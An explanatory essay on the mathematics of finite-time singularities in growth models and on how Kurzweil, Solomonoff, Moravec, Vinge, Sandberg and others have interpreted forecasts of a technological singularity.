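# Forecasts of Infinite Technological Growth: Literal Predictions or Signs That a Model Has Failed

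## How a growth curve can reach infinity on a date

In *Doomsday* (*Science*, 1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to nearly two thousand years of world population estimates and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the population is still finite. What does it mean, then, when an equation that fits real data well reaches infinity on a particular date?

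Forecasts of infinite growth appear in demography, economics and writing about artificial intelligence. They rely on equations with a finite-time singularity, which means that the solution grows past every finite value before a particular date, called the blow-up date and usually written t*. A singularity requires a specific kind of feedback, and most growing quantities, including some that grow extremely fast, are finite at every date.

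### Five kinds of growth

A is the quantity that grows (such as population, economic output or computer speed), t is time in years, and dA/dt is the rate per year at which A is growing at time t. A₀ is the value of A at the start, and k is a constant.

Linear growth adds the same amount every year: dA/dt = k, so A = A₀ + kt.

A quantity that grows exponentially increases by the same percentage every year. Its growth follows dA/dt = kA, which gives A = A₀e^(kt), and its doubling time is constant at about 0.69/k. At 3.5 per cent a year, it doubles in roughly 20 years, whether it starts at a thousand or a billion.

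In super-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Some super-exponential curves reach infinity at a finite date. Others remain finite at every date, such as the solution of dA/dt = A log A discussed in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

Hyperbolic growth is the best-known kind that reaches infinity on a specific date. Its formula is A = C/(t* - t), or a power of that expression, with C a constant. The bottom of the fraction is the time left until t*, and as it shrinks towards zero, A grows without bound. In the basic case, the growth rate is 1 divided by the years left, which gives 2.5 per cent a year with 40 years to go and 10 per cent a year with 10 to go.

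Logistic growth follows an S-curve, beginning like an exponential and then levelling off at a ceiling K. Its equation is dA/dt = kA(1 - A/K), and its solution is A = K/(1 + be^(-kt)), where b depends on the starting point. The factor (1 - A/K) lowers the percentage growth rate as A rises. When A is 1 per cent of the ceiling, the factor is 0.99 and the growth is almost impossible to tell from an exponential. At half the ceiling the percentage rate has fallen by half, and near the ceiling growth almost stops.

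Biologists had long used the logistic equation, in which a population's percentage growth rate falls as the population gets larger. Von Foerster and colleagues granted that it fitted fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well, but they dropped it for humans because people communicate and cooperate. They reasoned that a larger human population might be better at keeping its members alive, and so would grow at a faster percentage rate than a small one. Their curve reaches infinity because the growth rate rises with population instead of falling.

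### Why an exponent above 1 produces a date

One equation covers the linear, exponential and hyperbolic cases together:

dA/dt = kA^r

The feedback exponent r measures how strongly the size of A affects the speed of its growth. With r = 0, there is no feedback and growth is linear. Doubling A doubles the yearly gain when r = 1 and quadruples it when r = 2.

When r = 1, dividing both sides by A gives dA/A = k dt. Integrating gives log A = log A₀ + kt, which is the exponential A = A₀e^(kt). A is therefore finite at every date.

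Now take r = 2. Dividing by A² gives dA/A² = k dt, and integrating gives

1/A = 1/A₀ - kt

The reciprocal 1/A falls in a straight line over time, so it reaches zero on a definite date, 1/(kA₀) years after the start. A becomes infinite on that date, t*. Solving for A gives A = (1/k)/(t* - t), which is the same hyperbola as before, with C = 1/k. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms puts the 1960 population fit in this form, with an exponent close to 2.

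The same steps work for every r above 1. In each case, 1/A^(r-1) falls in a straight line and reaches zero after 1/((r - 1)kA₀^(r-1)) years. For r below 1, A grows as a power of time and has no blow-up date. At r = 1/2, for instance, A grows roughly as the square of the years elapsed.

Doubling times also show why the boundary falls at exactly 1. Under this equation, each doubling takes 2^(1-r) times as long as the one before it. At r = 1 that ratio is 1, so every doubling takes equally long and infinitely many of them take forever. At any r above 1 the ratio is less than 1, so the doubling times shrink by a constant ratio and have a finite sum, even though there are infinitely many of them.

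The date depends heavily on the exponent r. If the first doubling takes 20 years, the whole infinite series of doublings takes 40 years at r = 2, about 68 years at r = 1.5, about 300 years at r = 1.1 and about 2,900 years at r = 1.01. An exponent just above 1 still gives a blow-up date, but it is too remote to plan around, and a small error in measuring r can move it by centuries.

### Forty years to go

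Suppose that A = C/(t* - t), that t* is 40 years away, and that A now equals 1 (so C = 40). A doubles each time the remaining time halves, so the first doubling takes 20 years, the next takes 10, then 5, then 2.5, and infinitely many doublings fit within the 40 years. The table compares this curve with an exponential that doubles every 20 years.

| Years elapsed | Years left | Hyperbolic growth | Exponential growth |
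|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 30 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 | 10 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 35 | 5 | 8 | 3.4 |
| 37.5 | 2.5 | 16 | 3.7 |
| 40 | 0 | infinite | 4 |

For the first 20 years the exponential is slightly ahead, and someone with only those years of noisy data would struggle to tell which curve they were on. The difference becomes clear only late, and then it grows very quickly. After ten doublings the hyperbola is at 1,024, with about two weeks left before it reaches infinity. After twenty it has passed a million with 20 minutes left, and after thirty it has passed a billion with just over a second left.

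Von Foerster and colleagues drew the same contrast for their own curve, whose doubling time shrinks in proportion to the time left before it reaches infinity. Shendruk (2026) reports in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that under their formula the human population doubles about every 30 years in 1960, every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. People cannot reproduce that fast, so a hyperbolic curve for population must fail before its date, though we cannot work out when from the mathematics alone.

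### The word "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops having a finite value, and t* is one. The technological singularity is a supposed turning point in history caused by technology. People often confuse the two, but the idea of a technological singularity has its own history, and infinite quantities play only a small part in it.

The earliest source that writers on the subject usually cite is an obituary. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about how technology was advancing faster and faster. It seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam gives no equation, date or quantity that becomes infinite, and he leaves it unclear which of the two men chose the word. If they meant it technically, it was the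 wrong term for a hyperbola. In complex analysis, the point where C/(t* - t) goes to infinity is called a pole, whereas a function near an essential singularity approaches no limit, finite or infinite.

The statistician I. J. Good described a feedback mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He did not specify how long each machine takes to produce its successor or how much better the successor is, so his argument leaves r, as used above, undetermined and does not imply a blow-up date.

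According to *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the word "singularity" its present use in a 1983 opinion article. Vinge's 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, and a 2005 book by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil then popularized it, Chalmers adds. In the essay, Vinge interpreted von Neumann as still thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge considered the creation of greater-than-human intellects to be the essence of the singularity.

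Growth does reach infinity in one version of the argument, which Chalmers calls the speed explosion and traces to a 1985 article by the artificial intelligence researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers. Once the designers are themselves computers, each doubling speeds up the design work. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and after four years there have been infinitely many. This is another form of the r = 2 case. Speed grows in proportion to itself per year of design work, and the design work runs faster in proportion to speed, so A enters the equation twice.

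Chalmers does not expect the series to run to its end, because the laws of physics forbid it, though he thinks speed and intelligence might both reach whatever limits physics allows. He reserves a "very strict" sense of "singularity" for the case where they go to infinity. His own use of the word requires only Good's intelligence explosion.

*An overview of models of technological singularity*, by Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the fullest classification of what "technological singularity" means. Sandberg found nine meanings in the literature and, for most of them, named people or groups who had used them.

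| Meaning | What it refers to | Associated with |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Kurzweil, Smart |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of new technology | Flake |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Yudkowsky |
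| Emergence of superintelligence | Someone creates an intelligence greater than human | Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future unforeseeable | Vinge |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | Teilhard de Chardin, Turchin, Heylighen |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises the payoffs and the instability until a crisis changes the dynamics | Sornette, West |
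| Inflexion point | Growth follows a logistic curve and passes from speeding up to slowing down | Modis, the Extropian FAQ |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite in finite time | "Few, if any" |

Only the last entry needs a mathematical singularity. Sandberg's possible exception to "few, if any" is the physicist Frank Tipler, whose theory places an infinite amount of information at the final collapse of the universe, which is very different from a forecast about technology. Sandberg also complained that the shared name had done harm, because critics assumed that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one and therefore dismissed the whole subject as unphysical.

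Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, matched the meanings of "singularity" to the equations that people had proposed for them. He found that models of economic growth normally produce finite-time singularities when knowledge production has economies of scale. The models by Vinge, Solomonoff and the roboticist Hans Moravec also produce them. Fifteen years later, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reports much the same situation in current work on AI that improves AI. The equations often contain a date when some quantity becomes infinite, but the paper's author is not sure that anyone in the field believes this will actually happen.

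Most people who write down these equations do not expect a literal infinity, but they disagree about what to put in its place. Kurzweil expects a transformation of human life near the forecast date, in which no quantity has to become infinite. Vinge expects a prediction wall, a point beyond which present methods cannot forecast because minds greater than ours will be shaping events. Sandberg says a blow-up date can mark the edge of a model's range of validity, the span over which the equation describes its subject well. Some factor the model left out would take over before t*. Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, thinks the curve was an S-curve from the start and that forecasters have mistaken its lower half for unlimited growth.

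## Kurzweil's case for a real event at a forecast date

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil calls the word "singularity" a metaphor and denies that rates of change will become infinite. He expects that by 2045 people will have merged with AI and become millions of times more intelligent. He supports that date with a law about how technology grows, a set of equations and a long record of the price of computing.

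### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He argues that both processes speed up because each stage uses methods produced by the one before. In a short statement of the law for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he gives computers as the example. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. Later engineers used computer workstations that filled in many of the details of the next design.

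As computing becomes more cost-effective, people put more money and effort into improving it. This adds what Kurzweil calls a second level of exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

The last part of the law deals with the objection that every method runs out, which Kurzweil accepts. A paradigm, his word for a way of solving a problem, gives exponential growth until it has exhausted its potential, and then a different paradigm takes over. Computing went through mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors before it reached integrated circuits. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019 and a sixth method to continue the trend.

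This is the weakest part of the argument, because nothing in the law guarantees that a successor will be ready in time. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, relied on the same run of replacements. He could foresee new technologies that would keep costs falling for several more orders of magnitude. For later ones, he wrote, we have only "a faith based on performance of the past".

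Kurzweil estimated in 2001 that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling every decade. The next 25 years would therefore bring a century of progress at the 2001 rate, and the whole 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of it. These totals follow if progress throughout each decade runs at the rate reached by the decade's end: 20 years' worth in the first decade, 40 in the second, and 40 in the first half of the third. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the first 25 years bring about 67 years' worth and the century about 15,000, so the totals are enormous but finite either way.

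Some readers have still found an infinity in Kurzweil's argument. Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, takes Kurzweil to mean that progress doubles in 14 years, then in 7, then in 3.5 and so on. By the fifteenth doubling, about 27 years in, all the technological change of the twentieth century would fit into roughly eight hours. Bess considers this absurd and blames exponential growth, but doubling times that keep halving describe hyperbolic growth, which in this case would reach infinity after 28 years. If the rate of progress instead doubles every decade, the first 20 years' worth of progress takes about 12.5 years, the next 20 takes 6.6, the next 4.5 and the next 3.4. These intervals keep shrinking, but so slowly that their sum has no limit, so progress doesn't become infinite at any finite date.

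### Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil set out the mathematics in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. V is the power of computation, in calculations per second per unit of cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

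V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth. This represents the law's first step, in which each stage is used to build the next.

For the second step he adds N, the resources that people devote to computation, and assumes that N grows exponentially, as N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to N times V:

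dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The percentage growth rate of W is c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which rises exponentially. If time starts at zero, the solution is

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) - 1)]

This is double exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. It is super-exponential, but W is finite at every date. If knowledge now doubles every year and its growth rate doubles every 30 years, then in 30 years knowledge will double every six months, and in 60 years every three months. If growth instead follows a hyperbola with r = 2 and the next doubling takes a year, infinitely many doublings occur within two years.

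Kurzweil had data that seemed to justify the second exponential. In 2001 he plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, the points curved upwards. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, then every two years until 1966, and was doubling every year by the time he wrote.

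### Where 2029 and 2045 come from

The 2005 appendix turns that curve into dates. Its fitted formula for S, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, is

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((Year - 1900)/100) - 11.00)

Kurzweil estimates that simulating the functions of a human brain takes 10^16 calculations per second, so simulating those of the human race, which he rounds to ten billion brains, takes 10^26. According to the formula, $1,000 buys the capacity of one brain in about 2023, a cent buys the same capacity in about 2037, and $1,000 buys the capacity of the whole human race in about 2049. He also notes that the world was already spending about a trillion dollars a year on computation. At 2049 prices, that would buy about a billion times the capacity of the human race, which is consistent with his forecast that machine intelligence will surpass biological intelligence by a factor of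 billions before 2050.

Each of these years is when the curve crosses a threshold Kurzweil chose, not a special point on the curve, and a different threshold would give a different year. But the curve is so steep that the choice has a limited effect on the date. Kurzweil also estimates that a simulation including the details of every connection between neurons would need 10^19 calculations per second, a thousand times the first estimate, but this moves the $1,000 brain only from 2023 to about 2031. People can therefore disagree widely about how much computing a transformation needs and still nearly agree on when it will be affordable, which is a good reason to take a forecast date seriously even when nothing becomes infinite on it.

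Cheap hardware is not enough to make a mind, so Kurzweil's 2029 forecast has a separate test. He predicted in 1999 that by 2029 an AI would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to be indistinguishable from a person in a text conversation. He thinks a machine that validly passes must have mastered language and common sense as humans possess them. He has a bet on the outcome with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules he describes as much harder than other versions of the test. He argues that a machine able to pass would be far beyond the best humans in most fields and would have to hide this from the judges, because instant answers to every mathematical problem would give it away.

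Kurzweil expects technology to connect the upper layers of the human neocortex to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. The nonbiological part of a person's mind would soon have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and millions of times by 2045. He calls this millionfold expansion the Singularity. He thinks people will adapt to the change because their own intelligence will be growing too.

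He has not moved either date since. MIT's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) describes an October 2025 lecture in which he again forecast a millionfold expansion of intelligence by 2045. He added that by about 2032 medical progress will give people back a year of life expectancy for every year they live, starting with those most diligent about their health. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* reports that on a podcast in early 2026 he said "I still predict 2029" for artificial general intelligence and kept 2045 for the Singularity. By then his 2029 forecast had become cautious, and he mentioned that Elon Musk expected the same milestone in 2026.

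Kurzweil has changed his growth curve more than his forecast dates. His 2024 book presents the price record from 1939 to 2023 as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, and that year he called it "absolutely straight" in an interview on the radio programme Science Friday. A straight line means a constant percentage growth rate, without the second exponential he included in 2001 and 2005. He reports that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in the early 2020s as in 2005, and that the doubling time is about 16 months. The 2005 formula implies growth of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023, roughly 20 times the reported increase. At one doubling every 16 months, even starting from the level that the formula gives for 2023, $1,000 would not buy the capacity of the human race until about 2067.

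Kurzweil nevertheless writes that the world has stayed on schedule. He can point to progress that hardware prices don't measure, since better algorithms and larger datasets produced several AI breakthroughs sooner than experts had expected. This progress supports his 2029 forecast, which is about what machines can do. It supports his 2045 forecast less, because his published projection to mid-century relied on a curve that his later data do not follow.

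### Solomonoff's equation

Kurzweil's equations have no blow-up date, but several earlier ones do. The simplest is the speed explosion that Chalmers traces to Solomonoff, in which the doublings of computer speed take 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... = 4 years. Solomonoff's article does not contain this series. He assumes that the cost of computing halves every four years while only humans work on it. Once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the research community is twice as large, and the cost halves every two years.

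He then lets the artificial community grow continuously. Let c be the size of the whole research community, with the human part fixed at 1, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. R is the yearly spending on machine researchers. His two equations are

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The first means that the community grows by whatever the year's money buys. The second means that computing gets cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers, human and artificial. Solomonoff sets A at 0.1733, so that x doubles every four years if the community stays at its original size. Together the equations give

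dc/dt = A(c² - 1)/2 + R

The c² makes this equation similar to the r = 2 case, and c reaches infinity at a finite date for any spending above zero. When R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the entire human community, and Solomonoff gives the time to infinity as 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it is 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it is 21.51. (Solving the equation exactly gives 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38.) Cutting the budget by 99 per cent makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from falling prices.

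Solomonoff also gave approximate dates. In 1985 he guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars, so a community of 10,000 such machines would cost 100 billion dollars. After forty years of repeated halving, that cost would fall to 100 million dollars in about 2025. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, which would put the "infinity point" about 11 years later.

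He did not believe in the infinity, writing that infinities like this one in science usually show that the equations are breaking down as the point approaches. "Though infinity is a bit high", he thought it very likely that the community could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. For comparison, he listed the inventions and discoveries of the previous century, from relativity and aeroplanes to lasers and digital computers, and asked readers to imagine all of them arriving in a single year.

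In Solomonoff's equation, the level at which growth stops has little effect on the date it stops. With R = 0.1, c passes 10 about 14 months before the blow-up date and passes 100 about six weeks before it. If some limit stopped growth at a hundredfold, the blow-up date would be only about six weeks too late as a forecast of when that happened. This assumes the equation holds until then, which Solomonoff thought depended above all on whether the cost of computing kept falling.

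### Moravec's equations

Vinge's 1993 essay describes machines that create still more intelligent machines on ever shorter timescales, but contains no equations. Moravec supplied some in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He first assumes that each addition to knowledge, W, multiplies computer speed, V, so that V = e^W in units chosen to eliminate all the constants.

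If a fixed number of humans add to knowledge at a steady pace, then dW/dt = 1 and V = e^t, which is Moore's law. If computers do all the work, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed: dW/dt = V. The solution is V = -1/t, where t is negative and counts up to zero, and this is the familiar hyperbola with its infinity at t = 0. Moravec considered a mixture more realistic, with humans carrying on as before while computers gradually overtake them:

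dW/dt = 1 + V, which gives V = 1/(e^(-t) - 1)

This mixed curve also reaches infinity at t = 0, but for most of its length it is nearly indistinguishable from Moore's law. If speed doubles every two years when humans work alone, then nine years before t = 0 computers are only about 5 per cent faster than they would have been without help from computers. One year before that date, they are more than three times as fast as they would have been.

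Moravec soon decided that V = e^W was too optimistic. It assumes that innovations are all independent, but a lot of new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect. He tried weaker versions, and the singularity remained with V = e^√W but disappeared with V = W. He then supposed that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, so that V = W², and to his surprise the singularity came back.

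Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked for the boundary between growth that stays finite at every date and growth that reaches infinity at a particular date. With x as the growing quantity, starting at 1, he found that dx/dt = x(1 + log x) gives x = exp(e^t - 1), a double exponential with no blow-up date. Squaring the bracket gives x = exp(t/(1 - t)), which reaches infinity at t = 1. The two curves are still close at t = 0.5, at 1.9 and 2.7, so someone fitting early data could easily pick the wrong one. By t = 0.9 they are at 4.3 and about 8,100, and at t = 1 the first has reached only 5.6 while the second is infinite.

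### Why Kurzweil stopped at n log n

Kurzweil, Vinge and Moravec discussed these equations, and Sandberg quotes Kurzweil's side of the exchange. Kurzweil found it hard to justify in theory a growth rate equal to knowledge raised to any power above 1. He thought he could justify an extra factor of log W, by analogy with a network. If the number of internet users doubles, the internet's value to each user rises only a little, roughly with the logarithm of the number of users. The total value of a network of n users is then proportional to n log n. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed n², which Kurzweil considered an overstatement.

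Applying this to knowledge gives dW/dt = W + W log W, the same equation as Moravec's double exponential. Metcalfe's n² would have given a hyperbola. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that a logarithm could arise in a similar way if each AI researcher benefits slightly from the work of all the others. But it treats this as a narrow case that other effects could easily disrupt.

Kurzweil also objects to the infinity itself. In the 2005 appendix he writes out the equations with powers above 1, notes that they all have singularities, and argues that "it is hard to imagine infinite knowledge" in a world with finite matter and energy. This is a convincing reason to doubt that W will ever be infinite, but a poor reason to reject the equation for earlier growth. A quantity can follow a hyperbola through many doublings and depart from it well before reaching any physical limit, and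 Solomonoff used his equation in that way.

Sandberg objects to Kurzweil's assumption that the resources, N, grow by a steady exponential that depends only on the date. Sandberg saw no reason why they shouldn't grow with knowledge instead, since better technology enlarges the economy that pays for computers. If N is proportional to W, then Kurzweil's equation dW/dt = c₂NV becomes dW/dt = kW², and W again becomes infinite at a finite date. Sandberg thought that any positive feedback from W to N would have much the same effect. That is slightly too strong, because resources that rose only with the logarithm of knowledge would still give a double exponential. But resources that grow as any positive power of knowledge, however small, produce a singularity.

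The objection is more awkward for Kurzweil because his law already describes this feedback. In its second step, people commit more resources to computing because computing has become more effective. His 2001 essay also imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times as intelligent and as fast as today's, who find ways to become even more intelligent and faster until they make a century of progress in an hour. This scenario is closer to Solomonoff's equation than to Kurzweil's. Growth stays finite in Kurzweil's mathematics because he replaced a feedback loop with a function of time.

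### Who expects an actual infinity?

Kurzweil and Solomonoff rejected the literal reading in print. Moravec was testing which assumptions lead to an infinity. He wrote of a "glorious singularity" at t = 0, but did not forecast an infinity or give a calendar date in either of his notes.

Tipler is the one possible exception that Sandberg found. In Tipler's Omega Point theory, the universe's final collapse takes a finite time by the clock but an infinite time as experienced from within, so nobody living through it would ever reach the end. Sandberg adds that there would be no "after" either.

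## Vinge's prediction wall

Vinge did not expect an infinity either. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson records that he invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's idea in 1998, and that thirteen did. In his replies, Vinge wrote that the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" was probably its suggestion that something becomes infinite, which he had never meant. He had taken the word from general relativity as a metaphor for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it.

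### From a panel in 1982 to the 1993 essay

Vinge recalled in a 2001 interview that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He argued that things would change very soon after anyone created a human-equivalent intelligence, and that the result would be "in some sense unknowable" because the creative impetus would no longer come from people. The entry *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes this interview and his opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, which Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists as his first publication on the subject. The piece described a transition "impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Vinge thought it was already troubling science fiction writers, who could set a story more than a century ahead only if a nuclear war in between slowed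 progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge made this into a general argument. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can imagine the results of an action before taking it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations much faster still would be as different from us as we are from the lower animals. Their arrival would be "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Science fiction writers felt this point as "an opaque wall across the future".

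Vinge argues that our models of the future may fail once greater minds make the discoveries and decisions, because those models assume that people make them. This argument doesn't depend on a particular growth curve. Sandberg illustrates this with a "linear singularity", in which human intelligence stays constant at X while machine intelligence grows by the same amount each year, as a + bt. The machines overtake people after (X - a)/b years without any acceleration, and Vinge's argument would apply from then on. For the same reason, Sandberg doubts that historical growth data can support or refute a prediction wall.

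Vinge used a growth curve to estimate when greater-than-human intelligence would appear. He listed four ways it might happen: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend largely on hardware, which had improved at a remarkably steady rate for decades. Because enthusiasts had been saying "within thirty years" for thirty years, Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

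The year 2026 is therefore 21 years into his range, with four left. His condition was greater-than-human intelligence driving progress as a whole, so a machine that beats everyone at one task would not meet it.

### Smarter minds and faster change

Writers who say that nobody can forecast past the singularity may mean that the minds in charge will be too clever for us to predict. Vinge relied mainly on this argument. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed, would reach any human insight even after a thousand years of thinking. If the greater minds are as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs, then extra time to think won't help us predict what they will do.

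Others mean that change will be too fast for forecasts to be useful, which could happen even if the minds in charge were no better than ours. Vinge imagined a prisoner whose guards think a million times more slowly, so the prisoner would get through a year of thought in about 32 of the guards' seconds. The guards might understand every step afterwards, but if they took a week to agree on a plan, it would be about 19,000 years out of date for the prisoner.

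This version depends on how fast progress would be, and Vinge's case for that is weaker. By 1998 he was calling near-vertical progress only "a plausible side effect" of superintelligence. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, took him to be assuming that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved, and raised two problems. Progress had sped up greatly over the hundred thousand years to about 1900, while the human brain ran at the same speed. In the century after that, computer processors became enormously faster without much increase in the rate of progress, at least as economists measure it. Hanson thought most people would accept that our descendants might become hard to imagine over a billion years, but he could find no analysis to support Vinge's expectation that this would happen within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

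### Hamacher's measurable horizon

Small errors can also ruin a forecast by growing until they swamp it. This happens in a model by Hamacher, which Sandberg describes. Hamacher objected that the equations of Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil treat the economy as a single lump and leave out competition, coordination problems and the allocation of resources. He turned instead to the cobweb model, which economists use for farm prices. Farmers decide how much to plant by looking at the last price, and the size of the harvest then sets the next one:

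p(t+1) = D(q(t)) and q(t+1) = S⁻¹(p(t+1))

Here q is the quantity and p is the price. D(q) is the price at which buyers will take the quantity q, and S⁻¹ gives the quantity that producers will supply at a given price. Each season's quantity therefore determines the next season's. Depending on the shapes of the supply and demand curves, the market may settle down, repeat a cycle or fluctuate chaotically.

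In the chaotic case, two markets that start almost alike soon differ completely. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how quickly they separate. An initial error e₀ grows on average to about e₀e^(λt) after t seasons, as long as it is still small. If E is the largest error a forecaster can tolerate, the forecast is useful for

T = (1/λ) log(E/e₀)

seasons. Suppose that λ is 0.69 per season, so that errors double each season, and that a forecast becomes worthless when the error is as large as the quantity itself. Someone who knows today's quantity to one part in a thousand can forecast about ten seasons ahead. Measuring it a thousand times more accurately adds only ten more. Hamacher found that such a horizon became more likely as he varied the model to imitate substitution, in which one product displaces another.

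This is the most exact form of the prediction wall, but it has the least to do with Vinge, because it requires only a market with the right kind of feedback, not a superhuman mind or rapid growth. It also has no fixed date, since ten seasons from now the forecaster can measure the market again and forecast another ten seasons ahead. Beyond the horizon, only the market's exact path can't be predicted. A chaotic market can stay within a fixed range and have a stable average price, and an economist could forecast both for seasons far beyond T.

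### Predicting a win without the moves

The strongest challenge to Vinge's main argument concerns what it takes to predict a clever agent. In a 2007 piece for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described three schools of thought about the singularity, each with a core claim and a strong claim, and called Vinge's school the Event Horizon. Its core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind, and stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that only someone at least as smart as such a mind could know what it would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable.

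Yudkowsky thought that the three schools' core claims support each other but their strong claims tend to contradict each other. Anyone who projects Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is forecasting beyond Vinge's wall. Kurzweil does the same when he forecasts the state of human intelligence in 2045, because he expects AI to reach the human level by 2029 and people to extend their own minds far beyond it during the 2030s.

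In chess, the strong claim holds for moves but not for results. Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* compares Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, with an ordinary grandmaster. A weak player can only guess at the best move in a given position, and would make the same guess for both men, but can still predict that Kasparov will win. Yudkowsky also describes a friend driving him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he can confidently predict that the car will arrive at the airport.

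Both predictions depend on knowing what the other person wants and believing that they can get it. A forecaster who knew a superhuman mind's goals could expect it to achieve them by some route, but one who didn't know them could not predict the outcome. The chess prediction also depends on the opponent being confined to the board. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do in the game, but can be sure that it won't act outside it, for example by upsetting the board. A superhuman mind acting in the wider world would not be confined in this way.

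The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought we might well know a superintelligence's goals. In *Singularity and Predictability*, his contribution to the 1998 discussion, he reasoned that people will build the first superintelligence and that, unless they make a serious mistake, it will have the values they give it. It would then have great power to make the world fit those values, so forecasting the distant future would largely mean guessing what its makers will want. Bostrom acknowledged that it might be very hard to work out which arrangement of matter best satisfies a given value, and harder still to imagine living in the result. If the makers do make a serious mistake, his argument also fails, and the distant future is again unpredictable.

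He also objected on practical grounds that if nothing we know now bears on what happens after the singularity, we have no reason to try to make it go well, since we can't tell which actions would help. Vinge did not accept that conclusion. He wrote that if the transition is gradual, speculating about superhuman minds is "a matter of life and death".

### What stays predictable

A superhuman mind would have to obey the laws of physics, as we do. In the 1998 discussion, the physicist Michael Nielsen gave several examples of what these laws forbid, including sending signals faster than light and, by a theorem in quantum mechanics, copying an unknown quantum state. Vinge agreed that these were good examples of unreachable goals. But these limits leave an enormous range of possible futures, so a forecaster who knew only that a future was physically possible would know very little about it.

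Economic constraints would narrow the range further, though less reliably. Bostrom expected that if several independent superintelligences were competing, some of their behaviour would be predictable from ordinary economic reasoning. They would need energy and materials, and agents that waste resources tend to lose ground to more efficient ones. But he suspected there might be no such competition, in which case this reasoning would not apply.

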